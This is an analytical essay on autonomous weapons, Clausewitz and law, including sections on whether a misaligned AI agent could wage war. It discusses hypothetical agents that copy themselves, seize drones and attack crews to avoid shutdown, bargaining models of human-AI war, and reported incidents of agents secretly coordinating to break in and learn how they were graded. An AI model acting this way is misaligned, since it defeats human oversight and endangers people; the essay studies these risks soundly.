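The thesis is much more convincing for individual engagements than for whole wars. Drones in Ukraine find and hit targets within minutes, yet by summer 2026 the war had lasted more than four years, giving the governments involved plenty of time to revise their aims, seek allies and negotiate. The war went on despite these fast weapons because both sides could replace their losses. Ministers would run out of time to act only if a few minutes could decide a war or make it irreversible, as in an attack on nuclear forces.

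Allen and Husain also left people a substantial role, giving broad instructions at the start while machines planned, acted and adapted. This is close to how a mine works, since whoever sets it has no further control over it, and Clausewitz thought war was not like a mine.

### Rules written in advance

Governments can direct the fighting by setting a weapon's limits in advance, as they have always directed forces they could not reach. An admiral in the age of sail might spend months out of contact with his capital, but his written orders told him whom to fight and what to risk. A program's limits serve the same purpose, and a program will not disobey out of vanity or panic. Good rules can also prevent a flash war, in which automated forces escalate before people can intervene. Suppose automated batteries face each other across a border, and each takes ten seconds to reply to a shell. If neither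 fired back more shells than it had received, one accidental shell would lead to an exchange of at most one shell every ten seconds, which would give someone time to telephone.

This reply is strong on aims and proportion, but weaker in situations that the people who wrote the rule did not imagine. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles. Sunlight on high clouds had apparently caused the error. Had the Soviet government given a computer the rule "if the satellites report an attack, launch", the launch would have followed from the government's policy and begun a war that it did not want.

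An admiral could notice that his orders no longer made sense. A sufficiently capable program might notice this too, but it would then be directing the fighting by its own judgment, and the government could no longer say that its rules were directing it.

### A ceasefire that does not reach the weapons

The power to stop fighting is the hardest of Clausewitz's requirements to write into a program. Suppose state A has sent 12 uncrewed submarines into a strait with orders to sink state B's warships. Their batteries last 90 days. Each submarine rises once a day to check for a radio message, but jamming or bad weather blocks reception one time in five. On 1 March the two governments agree to a ceasefire, and A sends a recall.

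On average, 2.4 of the 12 submarines miss the first message. If the failures are independent, an average of about 0.5 are still fighting after the second day's message and 0.1 after the third, and the chance that at least one has missed all three is roughly 9 per cent. B will probably help by ending its jamming, since it now wants the message to get through as much as A does. But one submarine has a broken antenna and misses every message. On 6 March it sinks a frigate, killing 80 of B's sailors.

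B's government cannot easily tell whether A has broken the ceasefire or lost control of a submarine, and A would give the same account in either case. If B had authorised its missile batteries to respond automatically to attacks on its ships, they would have struck A's ports before either government had met.

A could have built in a safeguard, but each one has a price while the war is on.

| Rule in the submarine | Longest it could fight after the ceasefire | Cost during the war |
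|---|---|---|
| Fight until the battery runs out | 90 days | None |
| Stop on receiving a recall | 90 days, if the recall never arrives | B may forge a recall |
| Attack only with permission received in the last 24 hours | One day | B can disarm the fleet by jamming |
| Shut down after ten days | Ten days | A must keep replacing submarines |

The problem of forged recalls predates AI. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese lieutenant on the Philippine island of Lubang, fought on until 1974 because he took the leaflets announcing Japan's surrender for an enemy trick. His orders had been clear, and he surrendered only when his former commander flew in and cancelled them. Governments have also made rules for weapons that outlive their purpose. A 1907 Hague convention requires unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour after the side that laid them loses control of them.

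So the reply about advance rules holds only in part here. A chose the target, the strait and the 90 days, and B can reasonably hold it responsible for the frigate. But on 6 March A's policy was peace, and the submarine was working against that policy. This is a small example of what Mattis worried about, a war on automatic pilot that served no political purpose.

A single stray submarine is a leftover of war, like a forgotten minefield. If thousands of systems on both sides kept fighting for months after their governments had made peace, the definition test would become relevant, because the violence would no longer serve anyone's political purpose.

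### Language models in simulated crises

A government might try to solve the problem of speed by letting a program make the political decisions as well. That would come close to Milevski's exception, an AI that does strategy. Researchers have given language models this role in games.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues simulated eight imaginary countries, each governed by a copy of the same language model, for 14 turns of one day each. On every turn, a model could choose from 27 actions, from negotiation to a full nuclear attack, and another language model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three situations (a calm start, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

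All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and none showed a significant overall tendency to de-escalate. They often built up arms against each other. GPT-3.5 escalated most among the models with safety training, and its average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26 even from the calm start. The most erratic model was GPT-4-Base, which lacked the later training that makes a model safer to use. It once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it," though nuclear strikes were rare.

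The scores depended partly on the weights the researchers chose. A violent attack added 28 points and a peaceful act subtracted 2, so a country needed 14 peaceful acts to cancel one attack. Different weights would have produced a different curve, but the models would still have launched the attacks.

The models are also old, but newer ones were no more restrained in Payne's 2026 simulations. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of his 21 games, and a model threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 16. Full-scale nuclear war was much rarer. Payne's games began in a nuclear crisis and Rivera's did not, so comparing their rates does not show a trend.

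#### What the games can show

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although several have been through serious nuclear crises. The games are therefore a poor guide to what governments run by people will do. They are also a poor guide to how often an AI in office would start a nuclear war, because listing nuclear options encourages players to use them, nobody dies when they do, and a model may treat the game as fiction. The sample is small too, with only twenty-one games among three models.

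In *Human vs. Machine*, Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave the same imaginary crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models simulating teams of such experts. The two groups broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes in the scenario affected them considerably. The experts were also playing a game, so the artificial setting probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

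The games are more informative about what a government would get by delegating such decisions. Different models given the same role and instructions behaved differently, and GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive when a game had a deadline. A defence ministry that changed its supplier, or only installed an update, might change how its country behaves in a crisis without any minister intending it. This weakens the claim that rules written in advance are policy, because much of a language model's behaviour comes from its training rather than from rules a government wrote.

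Software can also influence policy without deciding anything. Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) argues that AI can affect how people interpret their purposes and which courses of action they consider. A cabinet that chooses among three options still makes the decision, but whoever or whatever drew up the options has already influenced it. Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated advice too readily, would increase that influence, although human advisers have always had the same advantage when theirs was the only advice a cabinet received.

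### The American rules

In the United States, the main rule on human judgment is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, updated in January 2023. It requires weapons designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each shot. An officer may exercise enough judgment by sending an autonomous weapon to a well-understood place against a well-understood target.

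Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces receive them. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. Some systems, such as supervised guns that protect ships and bases from missiles, are exempt from review.

Another clause requires an autonomous weapon to finish its attack within a time and area that match its commander's intentions, and otherwise to break off the attack or ask an operator what to do. The submarine's 90-day patrol with no expiry would fit this requirement badly if the commander intended it to fight only while the war lasted. However, the clause governs weapon design, and even a well-designed weapon can lose contact with its operator if its antenna breaks.

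The directive concerns weapons, so it does not settle who may decide to start a war. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That was a political statement, and nobody can easily verify how another country's command system works.

A defence secretary can change a department directive without a vote in Congress. In July 2026, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, still thought the existing definitions needed only an update, though he considered the lack of agreement on what an autonomous weapon is a serious gap. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported progress on legislation that month, but the panel's approval alone does not make the rules law.

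Meanwhile the administration was pressing for more AI and autonomy. In June, President Trump directed the armed forces to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). In October the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later an internal memo set deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). None of this abolishes the requirement for "appropriate" human judgment, but that word can be read broadly or narrowly, and the people who interpret it are under orders to move quickly.

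### The UN talks

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so one government can block the rest. In September 2026 its expert group finished three years of work with a report that all members accepted. They agreed that complying with international law requires human control and judgment.

The United States and Russia were among the governments that weakened the text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what was removed, including references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The loss of predictability matters most here, because a government can direct a weapon through advance rules only if it can foresee how the weapon will apply them. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had argued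 in August that human control would not be meaningful without such requirements.

The Red Cross also wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to limit the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. That limit would have ruled out attacks on a civilian petrol station like the one in Zaporizhzhia. The governments adopted neither proposal.

Members also read the agreed words differently. Russia said in September that each state should decide what forms and methods of control to use, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey said it understood the wording to set no new legal standard and not to require constant, direct human control. Greece had preferred the earlier phrase "human judgement and control" to the new "control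 and human judgment", in which "human" no longer describes "control". It accepted the change because the text made clear that people exercise the control, according to the United Nations transcript of its statement.

In late October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on AI weapons, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) met in Geneva from 16 November to consider a proposal to negotiate a treaty text by 2028, and ended in the early hours of 21 November. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened that night. At about two in the morning, the draft still referred to negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both parts, and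 by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed.

The experts now have until the end of 2028 to write an instrument, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. The conference's Swiss president called this a significant step forward, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), while the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called it a diluted mandate. The campaigners seem closer to the truth, since the same two governments can veto whatever the experts write. The existing laws of war still apply to autonomous weapons. They restrict whom an army may attack and how, but do not require a government to be able to recall a weapon once its purpose has changed.

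### When delegated force still serves policy

Delegated force remains an instrument of policy if a government chose its aim and limits, the system keeps to those limits in practice, and it will stop before the government's purpose is likely to change. The last condition depends much more on how long a system acts alone than on whether anyone approves each shot. The Zaporizhzhia drone flew badly and nobody could recall it, but it still served Russian policy, because a small drone cannot stay in the air for long and Russia was not about to make peace in that time. A submarine acting alone on a 90-day patrol needs an expiry date or a reliable means of recall, because governments can end a war in much less than 90 days.

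AI command of a week-long operation could meet these conditions if ministers set its limits and could still reach it, though testing whether it kept to those limits would be harder than testing a missile. A language model that governed its country's response to a crisis would have trouble with the second condition, because nobody yet knows how to state in advance what it will do. A system authorised to answer a reported attack with nuclear missiles could obey its rule and still fail the third, since a government that discovered the report was false could not call the missiles back. Policy would have shaped that war only when someone wrote the rule, so Clausewitz's reason for distinguishing war from a mine, that policy can keep directing a war after it starts, would no longer hold.

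## Whether a misaligned AI agent could wage war

The submarine that sank a frigate after the ceasefire was pursuing an aim that a government had given it and then could not cancel. A misaligned agent, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its makers and users did not intend, raises a harder problem. If such an agent gained control of weapons and used them against people, it might be a belligerent (a party to a war), or only a malfunctioning weapon, a criminal, or a hazard like a forest fire.

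The difference affects how a government can respond. A government can threaten a belligerent, bargain with it and make peace with it, but it can't do any of these with a hazard such as a fire.

### What a belligerent needs

Clausewitz never listed the conditions for being a belligerent, but his definition of war implies four:

- **A will of its own.** A belligerent decides whether to fight and can change its mind, while a weapon carries out someone else's decision.
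- **A purpose.** It fights in order to get something.
- **Organised force.** It can use violence on a large scale and direct it, which a murderer or a rioting crowd cannot.
- **An opponent it can compel or come to terms with.** War is an attempt to make somebody submit, so there has to be somebody who could submit, refuse or settle.

When Clausewitz called war a collision of living forces, he was contrasting it with action on a lifeless mass, reasoning that an opponent who merely endured would not be waging war. The phrase could be read literally to exclude machines, but a program that counterattacks does more than endure. He seems to have cared whether an opponent fought back rather than whether it was alive, though he had no reason to imagine a lifeless opponent that could fight back.

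Resistance alone does not make a conflict a war. In 1932 the Australian army sent soldiers with machine guns against emus that were ruining wheat crops. The birds scattered into small groups and were very hard to shoot. People jokingly call this the "Emu War", but the emus had no demands, and no officer could have offered them terms.

### Case A: drones that ignore a recall

Suppose a state sends 40 drones to destroy an enemy's fuel depots, then agrees to a truce and recalls them. A software fault makes the drones discard the recall, and they keep attacking for six hours until their batteries run out.

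The drones have organised force, and they react to the enemy by dodging missiles and picking new routes. But they did not decide to fight and cannot decide to stop, and their only purpose is one their state has just given up. The enemy cannot frighten or bargain with them. It can threaten the state, but the state has no way to call them off. The attack is closest to an accident, like a cloud of poison gas that the wind carries over a border. If the enemy does not believe this and bombs the state, the result is an ordinary war between two governments.

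It is not always clear what counts as a fault. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), points out that AI systems learn their goals indirectly, and that a goal that matched the designers' intentions in training may produce different behaviour elsewhere. Suppose the drones were rewarded in training for every depot they destroyed, and learned that obeying a recall meant destroying fewer. They might then ignore recalls in order to destroy more depots. Engineers could test whether this was the cause by repairing the radio link, since drones that had only a faulty receiver would then go home, while drones with the learned goal would look for another way to continue.

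### Case B: an agent with an aim of its own

Suppose an AI agent that manages data centres copies itself to computers its operators do not control, then takes over a drone factory and 500 armed drones. It aims to keep running and to obtain more computing power. When the government sends crews to cut off its electricity, it attacks them and offers to stop if the power stays on. The government agrees and the attacks end. A month later an engineer cuts the power, and the attacks resume.

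This agent appears to meet all four conditions. The truce is the best evidence, since it shows that the agent uses violence to get something and stops when it has it. A gunman who takes hostages in a bank also makes demands and may keep a promise, but nobody calls that a war. The agent differs from him in using force on a larger scale and in wanting lasting control of resources that a state also claims. It certainly has the central control that Hugh Smith looked for in modern armed groups. Keeping a data centre powered is a doubtful political objective, but governing the region that supplies its power would be a clear one.

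#### The disaster view

Compagnoni would object that the agent also needs a freely chosen purpose to wage war, and that without one its violence would be "an unnatural disaster". He divides Clausewitz's definition of war into violence, purpose and a social element, and doubts that machines would have the last two. Human purposes grow out of biological needs and the emotions attached to them, and nobody knows what would replace those needs and emotions in a machine.

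He is right about some rogue systems. A program that fires at whatever moves, or whose goals change from day to day, is much more like a disaster than an enemy. But a belligerent does not seem to need freely chosen aims. Kings have gone to war over claims they inherited, and fear and ambition are products of evolution that no ruler chose. Clausewitz's definition requires a will to impose on someone, but it does not specify where that will must come from.

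Compagnoni himself cites the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who suggested that free will develops out of a strong, primitive mechanism for resisting compulsion. An agent that fights off the people sent to disconnect it is resisting compulsion, whatever else may be happening inside it. Compagnoni ties purpose to consciousness, and a general facing the 500 drones could observe whether the agent kept the truce but could not establish whether it was conscious.

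A better objection is that war has a social element. Compagnoni holds that war takes place between organised groups with a shared understanding of reality, so he doubts that people could wage war with a superintelligence. His objection would probably not apply to an agent built on language models like those in Payne's simulated crises, because such an agent would know what a truce is.

### Case C: an agent with human followers

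The agent might also have no drones. Suppose it earns money online, recruits several thousand people who believe it should govern, and pays for their rifles. They seize a provincial capital on its instructions.

This is much easier to recognise as a war, because the followers can hate, fear and surrender. It is still doubtful who the belligerent is. If the followers share the agent's aim and would go on fighting after somebody deleted it, they are a belligerent in their own right with an unusual leader, and the government can make peace with them. If they are hired men who think they work for an ordinary company, the will and the purpose belong to the agent. Its position would then be roughly that of a foreign government secretly funding a rebellion.

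Even if Compagnoni were right that a machine's aims are never its own, the disaster view would fail here, because the followers have purposes.

| | Case A: drones after recall | Case B: agent with weapons | Case C: agent with followers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will of its own | No | Yes, if it can choose to stop | Yes, in the followers at least |
| Purpose | Only one the state has given up | Yes, if its aim is stable | Yes |
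| Organised force | Yes, for a few hours | Yes | Yes |
| Opponent it can compel or come to terms with | No, only the state could settle | Yes, if it keeps agreements | Yes |
| Closest description | Accident | Belligerent | Belligerent, though perhaps not the agent itself |

How the law would treat an agent that met these conditions is a separate matter.

### Goldstein's bargaining model

Goldstein's account of war requires neither consciousness nor free choice. He defines war as any large-scale, violent and sustained conflict fought to achieve a goal. He considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can reason about what others will do, and have roughly human-level power. They would not need a government to wage war. A single agent, a swarm of identical agents, or a corporation made up of AI systems could fight, and the conflict might resemble a civil war, as most wars now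 do.

He then asks why two such parties would fight. War destroys things both sides want, so there should usually be a settlement both prefer. The political scientist James Fearon set out this argument in 1995 as the bargaining model of war.

Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1, a war would give all of it to the winner, and fighting would do each side damage worth 0.1. If both think A has a 0.7 chance of winning, A can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from a war and B can expect 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Any split that gives A between 0.6 and 0.8 is therefore better for both than fighting.

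Now suppose each side is optimistic. A puts its own chance at 0.9, while B thinks A's chance is only 0.5.

| | A's chance, as A sees it | A's chance, as B sees it | Least A will accept | Most B will let A have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| They disagree | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

In the second row, A wants at least 0.8 and B wants at least 0.4, which adds up to 1.2, so no split can satisfy both. In general, a peaceful split exists only if the gap between the two estimates is no larger than the combined cost of the war, which is 0.2 in this example. The lower that cost, the smaller the disagreement needed to start a war.

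#### Why the two sides might misjudge each other

Goldstein expects people and AI systems to disagree sharply about who would win. Nobody can convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of winning a war. The two sides would have no earlier war with each other to learn from, and they might fight mostly over computers and data, where even human armies have little experience. Biological weapons would not affect software, and people have a poor understanding of how AI systems reach their decisions.

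All this makes the outcome hard to predict. Two equally unsure sides might still agree on the odds, but Goldstein argues that AI systems may analyse evidence quite differently from people. He also expects many people to see AI as a docile tool and so assume that humans are certain to win. Each side also has a reason to bluff, which works better when its opponent knows little about its real strength.

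The claim about overconfidence is more convincing than the claim about different ways of thinking. Models trained on human writing have picked up some human habits of judgment, which might bring the two estimates closer together. An AI could also narrow the gap by demonstrating its strength, but the demonstration might have to cause real harm, and people could then fix whatever weakness it had used.

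#### Why they might not trust a deal

Two sides that agree about the odds of winning can still fight if those odds are about to change. Suppose the disputed prize is worth 1 in each of two years, and whoever wins a war in the first year keeps it for both. People have a 0.7 chance of winning now, but would have only a 0.1 chance after a sudden jump in AI capabilities. If they fight now, they can expect 2 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.3, where the 0.1 subtracted is their loss from fighting.

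The best possible deal for people would give them everything in the first year. In the second year the AI could expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from a war, so it would leave them at most 0.2. The whole deal would be worth 1.2 to them, less than they could expect from attacking at once. The AI could promise to take less later, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger. If people's chance of winning fell only to 0.5, the best deal would be worth 1.6 and peace would be possible. Goldstein therefore worries most about sudden jumps in AI capability, which could happen if larger models unexpectedly gain new abilities or if AI systems start to improve themselves.

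He compares this to Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to stop Iraq from growing stronger. Some of the most likely subjects of negotiation would also shift the balance of power. The AI would be much weaker from then on if people secured an off-switch, and people would be much weaker if the AI won the right to improve itself. Neither side could make such a concession and trust the other not to exploit it.

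#### Why such a war might have no limits

Human enemies often limit their wars without any formal agreement. Goldstein borrows the strategist Thomas Schelling's explanation that they settle on conspicuous lines, such as a coast, a river or the difference between nuclear and ordinary explosives. Goldstein illustrates the choice with a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one fights without limits, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing.

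In this game, a side does better by holding back only if the other side holds back too. If *q* is the chance that it will, holding back is worth 0.4*q* on average and total war is worth 0.3*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*). Holding back is better only when *q* is more than a half, so each side has to think that the other will probably observe the same limit.

An AI might have no civilians, cities or prisoners, so people would have nothing equivalent to spare in return for the AI sparing theirs. Its computers might also be in human cities, so people could hardly attack it without killing one another. Goldstein suggests creating artificial limits on the fighting, for instance by pairing each city with a computing cluster and announcing that if one is destroyed, the other will be too.

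His argument is about the ways people limit war now. It does not rule out two new enemies finding others. For example, they might both spare power stations and undersea cables, which each side would need.

#### An AI that has no need to bargain

The model works only when the AI's power falls within a certain range. Goldstein concedes that it would not apply to a vastly stronger AI, just as nobody uses it to study people who step on anthills. Suppose the AI had a 0.99 chance of winning and would lose only 0.001 of the disputed value by fighting. It would accept nothing less than 0.989 of that value. The model would still allow a deal, but it would leave people about 1 per cent, which might not be enough to live on.

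Goldstein calls the range in between a wide middle. His argument about power shifts makes this doubtful, because an AI that improves itself quickly would not stay in that range for long. People might have only a short time when they could sensibly bargain with it, and they would also have the strongest reason to attack it then.

A conflict beyond that range might hardly be a war in Clausewitz's sense either. If the AI wanted people out of the way and did not care whether they submitted, it would not be trying to compel them to do its will. For Clausewitz, war begins with resistance, and people would surely resist. But if their resistance did the AI no harm, the conflict would not be much more of a war than Australia's campaign against the emus. Compagnoni reaches a similar conclusion from the lack of mutual understanding, and Goldstein from the lack of cost.

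#### What Goldstein concludes

Goldstein concludes that there is a significant chance of war between people and AI systems of roughly human power, even if both act rationally. He recommends measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and encouraging trade between people and AI so that both would lose more by fighting. He also suggests giving AI systems a place in democratic institutions, or even a territory such as Antarctica. A territory would give an AI something to lose, and its border would be an obvious place to stop fighting. But it would also provide much of what an AI lacks as a belligerent, so it might make war more likely as well as easier to limit.

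The model assumes two parties that have aims and can make deals, so it is not evidence that a real misaligned agent would be such a party. It also treats humanity as one player, but some governments would probably ally with an AI against their rivals, and AI systems might fight each other. His analysis is most useful for case B, after people have found out that the agent will negotiate. It does not apply to case A, which Compagnoni's word "disaster" describes well enough.

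### How near such agents are

In February and March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust against security measures. METR expected this robustness to increase substantially within months.

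In July, agents at OpenAI came closer to organised force than any earlier agents had. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work separately on a very hard cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), about 1,200 of them found one another on a secret message board and formed a hierarchy in which one agent assigned jobs to the others. Roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

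These agents had a common aim and divided the work, but they lacked most of what a belligerent needs. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that the agents broke in to find out how OpenAI was grading them. They used no violence and wanted information rather than anyone's submission, so the break-in was closer to organized burglary than to war.

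Other incidents were less organised. The UK's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately left it connected to the internet, and its cybersecurity safeguards were off. By September, senators were holding a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", at which METR's president gave evidence (Painter (2026), *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The title describes the agents as attackers, but the subcommittee that held the hearing is responsible for disaster management.

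METR has since reviewed two sections of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined what the company had written about misalignment, working only from its internal report. They called their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

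Anthropic shared extensive non-public data for the other review, which METR published in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. If AI systems speed up their own development, the sudden shifts in power that Goldstein fears become more likely.

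No agent in these incidents controlled a weapon. For case B, an agent would have to escape, survive attempts to shut it down, and then seize armed force that people were guarding. Case C may require less, since an agent with money and persuasive arguments could start by recruiting volunteers. Kapoor and Narayanan think rogue agents are still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they do, and that known control methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. They also admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

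## How the law of armed conflict would classify such an agent

An AI agent might fit Clausewitz's idea of a belligerent and still legally be only someone's property. Judges who apply the law of armed conflict (also called international humanitarian law) consider who is fighting, how well organised the fighters are and how serious the violence is, not whether each side has a will and a political purpose.

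### Who can be a party

The law mostly uses the term "armed conflict" rather than "war", partly because governments often deny that they are at war. The ICRC's *How is the term "armed conflict" defined in international humanitarian law?* explains that whether an armed conflict exists is a question of fact and does not depend on a declaration of war or recognition by the parties.

According to PreventionWeb's *International Armed Conflict (IAC)*, an international armed conflict exists when one state uses armed force against another, even if the other does not fight back. An AI agent is not a state, so it could be a party only to a non-international conflict, in which at least one side is an armed group.

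The usual test for non-international armed conflict comes from a 1995 decision by the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia on whether it could try Duško Tadić. The judges held that an armed conflict exists when there is "protracted armed violence between governmental authorities and organized armed groups", or between such groups. The Tadić test has two requirements, the intensity of the violence and the organisation of the armed groups. Radin and Coats (2016) write in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Threshold of Non-International Armed Conflict* that both now reflect customary law.

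Courts judge intensity by the number of casualties, the weapons used, how far the fighting has spread, how many civilians have fled, and whether the government has sent in troops. They judge organisation by whether the group has a command structure, supplies and discipline, and whether it can coordinate operations and speak with one voice. None of these indicators is required. Radin and Coats think the most important reason for requiring organisation is that a group without it cannot make its members obey the law.

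Neither list includes a political purpose. In a 2005 judgment the tribunal held that a group's motives do not matter, so a drug cartel could in principle be a party to an armed conflict over smuggling routes, though Clausewitz would probably not have called that conflict a war.

### Who can be a combatant

Combatants are people with a legal right to fight. An enemy who captures them may not try them for lawful acts of war, and must treat them as prisoners of war and send them home when the fighting ends. This status exists only in international conflicts, so a government fighting a civil war can try captured rebels for murder or treason even if they obeyed the laws of war.

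Under the Third Geneva Convention of 1949, members of a militia fighting for a state qualify if they:

- have a commander who is responsible for his subordinates;
- wear a distinctive sign that others can recognise at a distance;
- carry their arms openly;
- obey the laws of war.

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, defines a party's armed forces as all organised forces, groups and units "under a command responsible to that Party for the conduct of its subordinates". These forces must also have a disciplinary system that enforces the law of armed conflict.

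In *Artificial intelligence as a new actor of international security*, Antunes applies the four conditions to an armed robot. The robot could easily wear a sign and carry its gun openly, and whether it obeyed the law would depend on its programming. He finds responsible command much harder to meet, because an officer who deploys the robot does not control the choices its developers built into it.

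Officers don't control every choice a soldier or a robot makes. They can train soldiers, give them orders and punish them, but punishment means little to a robot. The rules for prisoners of war, which cover food, pay and letters home, were also written for people. In law a robot is an object, and an enemy may destroy it if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage.

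Governments have mostly kept to this view. According to the Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025), a May 2025 draft from the UN expert group on autonomous weapons made clear that the law imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not on machines.

All of this is fairly settled, but no court has ruled on a misaligned agent. The conclusions below about cases A, B and C are therefore inferences, and the one about case A is much more reliable than the other two.

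### The drones that ignored a recall

The drones in case A kept attacking for six hours after a truce because of a software fault. They are weapons, so the question is whether their state is responsible for those attacks.

The main rules are in articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts often rely on them. Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is an act of that state. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) concludes that hostilities a state's armed forces conduct with the help of AI are therefore attributable to the state.

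Under Article 7, a state is responsible for its organs and officials acting in that capacity, even when they exceed their authority or disobey orders. The article does not literally cover the drones, which are neither organs nor officials. But it probably does not need to, since the army launched them and the army is an organ. Similarly, if a shell goes off course and hits a village, the strike is still attributed to the state that fired it.

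Attribution alone does not show that the state broke a rule. The state could plead *force majeure*, meaning that an unforeseen event beyond its control made it impossible to keep the truce. But under Article 23, this excuse fails if the state's own conduct helped cause the event. Choosing and launching drones with faulty software would probably count as such conduct.

The law is less clear about the truce. Under the Hague Regulations of 1907, a serious violation by one party entitles the other to renounce an armistice and, in urgent cases, to resume fighting at once. If private persons break it on their own initiative, the injured side may only demand their punishment or compensation. The drones fit neither rule well, because they belonged to one of the parties, but that party had not decided to attack. The enemy would have a good argument for applying the first rule, since no private person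 was involved.

The laws of war would still have applied during those six hours. IRMCT's *Temporal scope*, an entry in the Yugoslav tribunal's case-law database, quotes the Tadić ruling that these laws apply until the parties reach a general peace.

Antunes worries more about attribution. He points out that international law makes a state responsible for an outside group's acts only if the state controls the group closely. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for abuses by the Contras, Nicaraguan rebels it had armed, because it had not directed the abuses. Antunes fears that a state could similarly say it had no control over its weapons' programming.

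The rule about outside groups is not needed when an army launches its own drones. Antunes accepts that attribution would be straightforward if a state formally made AI part of its armed forces. His worry is more serious if a private company operates the drones, but even then the state might have broken another rule, as the United States did by intervening in Nicaragua through the Contras.

### The agent with its own drones

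In case B, where an agent with 500 armed drones defends its electricity supply, the fighting could well be intense enough for an armed conflict, but the organisation requirement is harder to meet.

| Indicator of organisation | Case B: agent with drones | Case C: agent with followers |
|---|---|---|
| Command structure | One program directs everything | The agent's orders pass through human officers |
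| Coordinated operations | Attacks on repair crews | Capture of a provincial capital |
| Supplies | A captured drone factory | Rifles and wages that the agent pays for |
| Discipline and ability to obey the law | Unknown, and depends on the agent | Likely, if the officers can punish followers |
| Speaking with one voice | Yes, it agreed to a truce and kept it | Yes, through the agent or the officers |

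On these indicators the agent looks better organised than many rebel movements. Yet the law is also based on the assumption that a group is a collective. Radin and Coats see an argument for applying the law to a group that has shrunk to five people because autonomous weapons do its fighting, since those five could now cause more violence than the police can handle. But they also doubt that the drafters imagined five people as a party, and think that accepting them as one might leave the organisation requirement almost meaningless.

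An agent with no human members is even harder to classify. Copying itself onto a thousand computers might not make it a group, because copies that share goals and act together are arguably a single decision-maker. The law also binds both sides of a conflict equally, and currently only people and the bodies they create can owe legal duties. Most likely, then, the government is the only party and there is no armed conflict.

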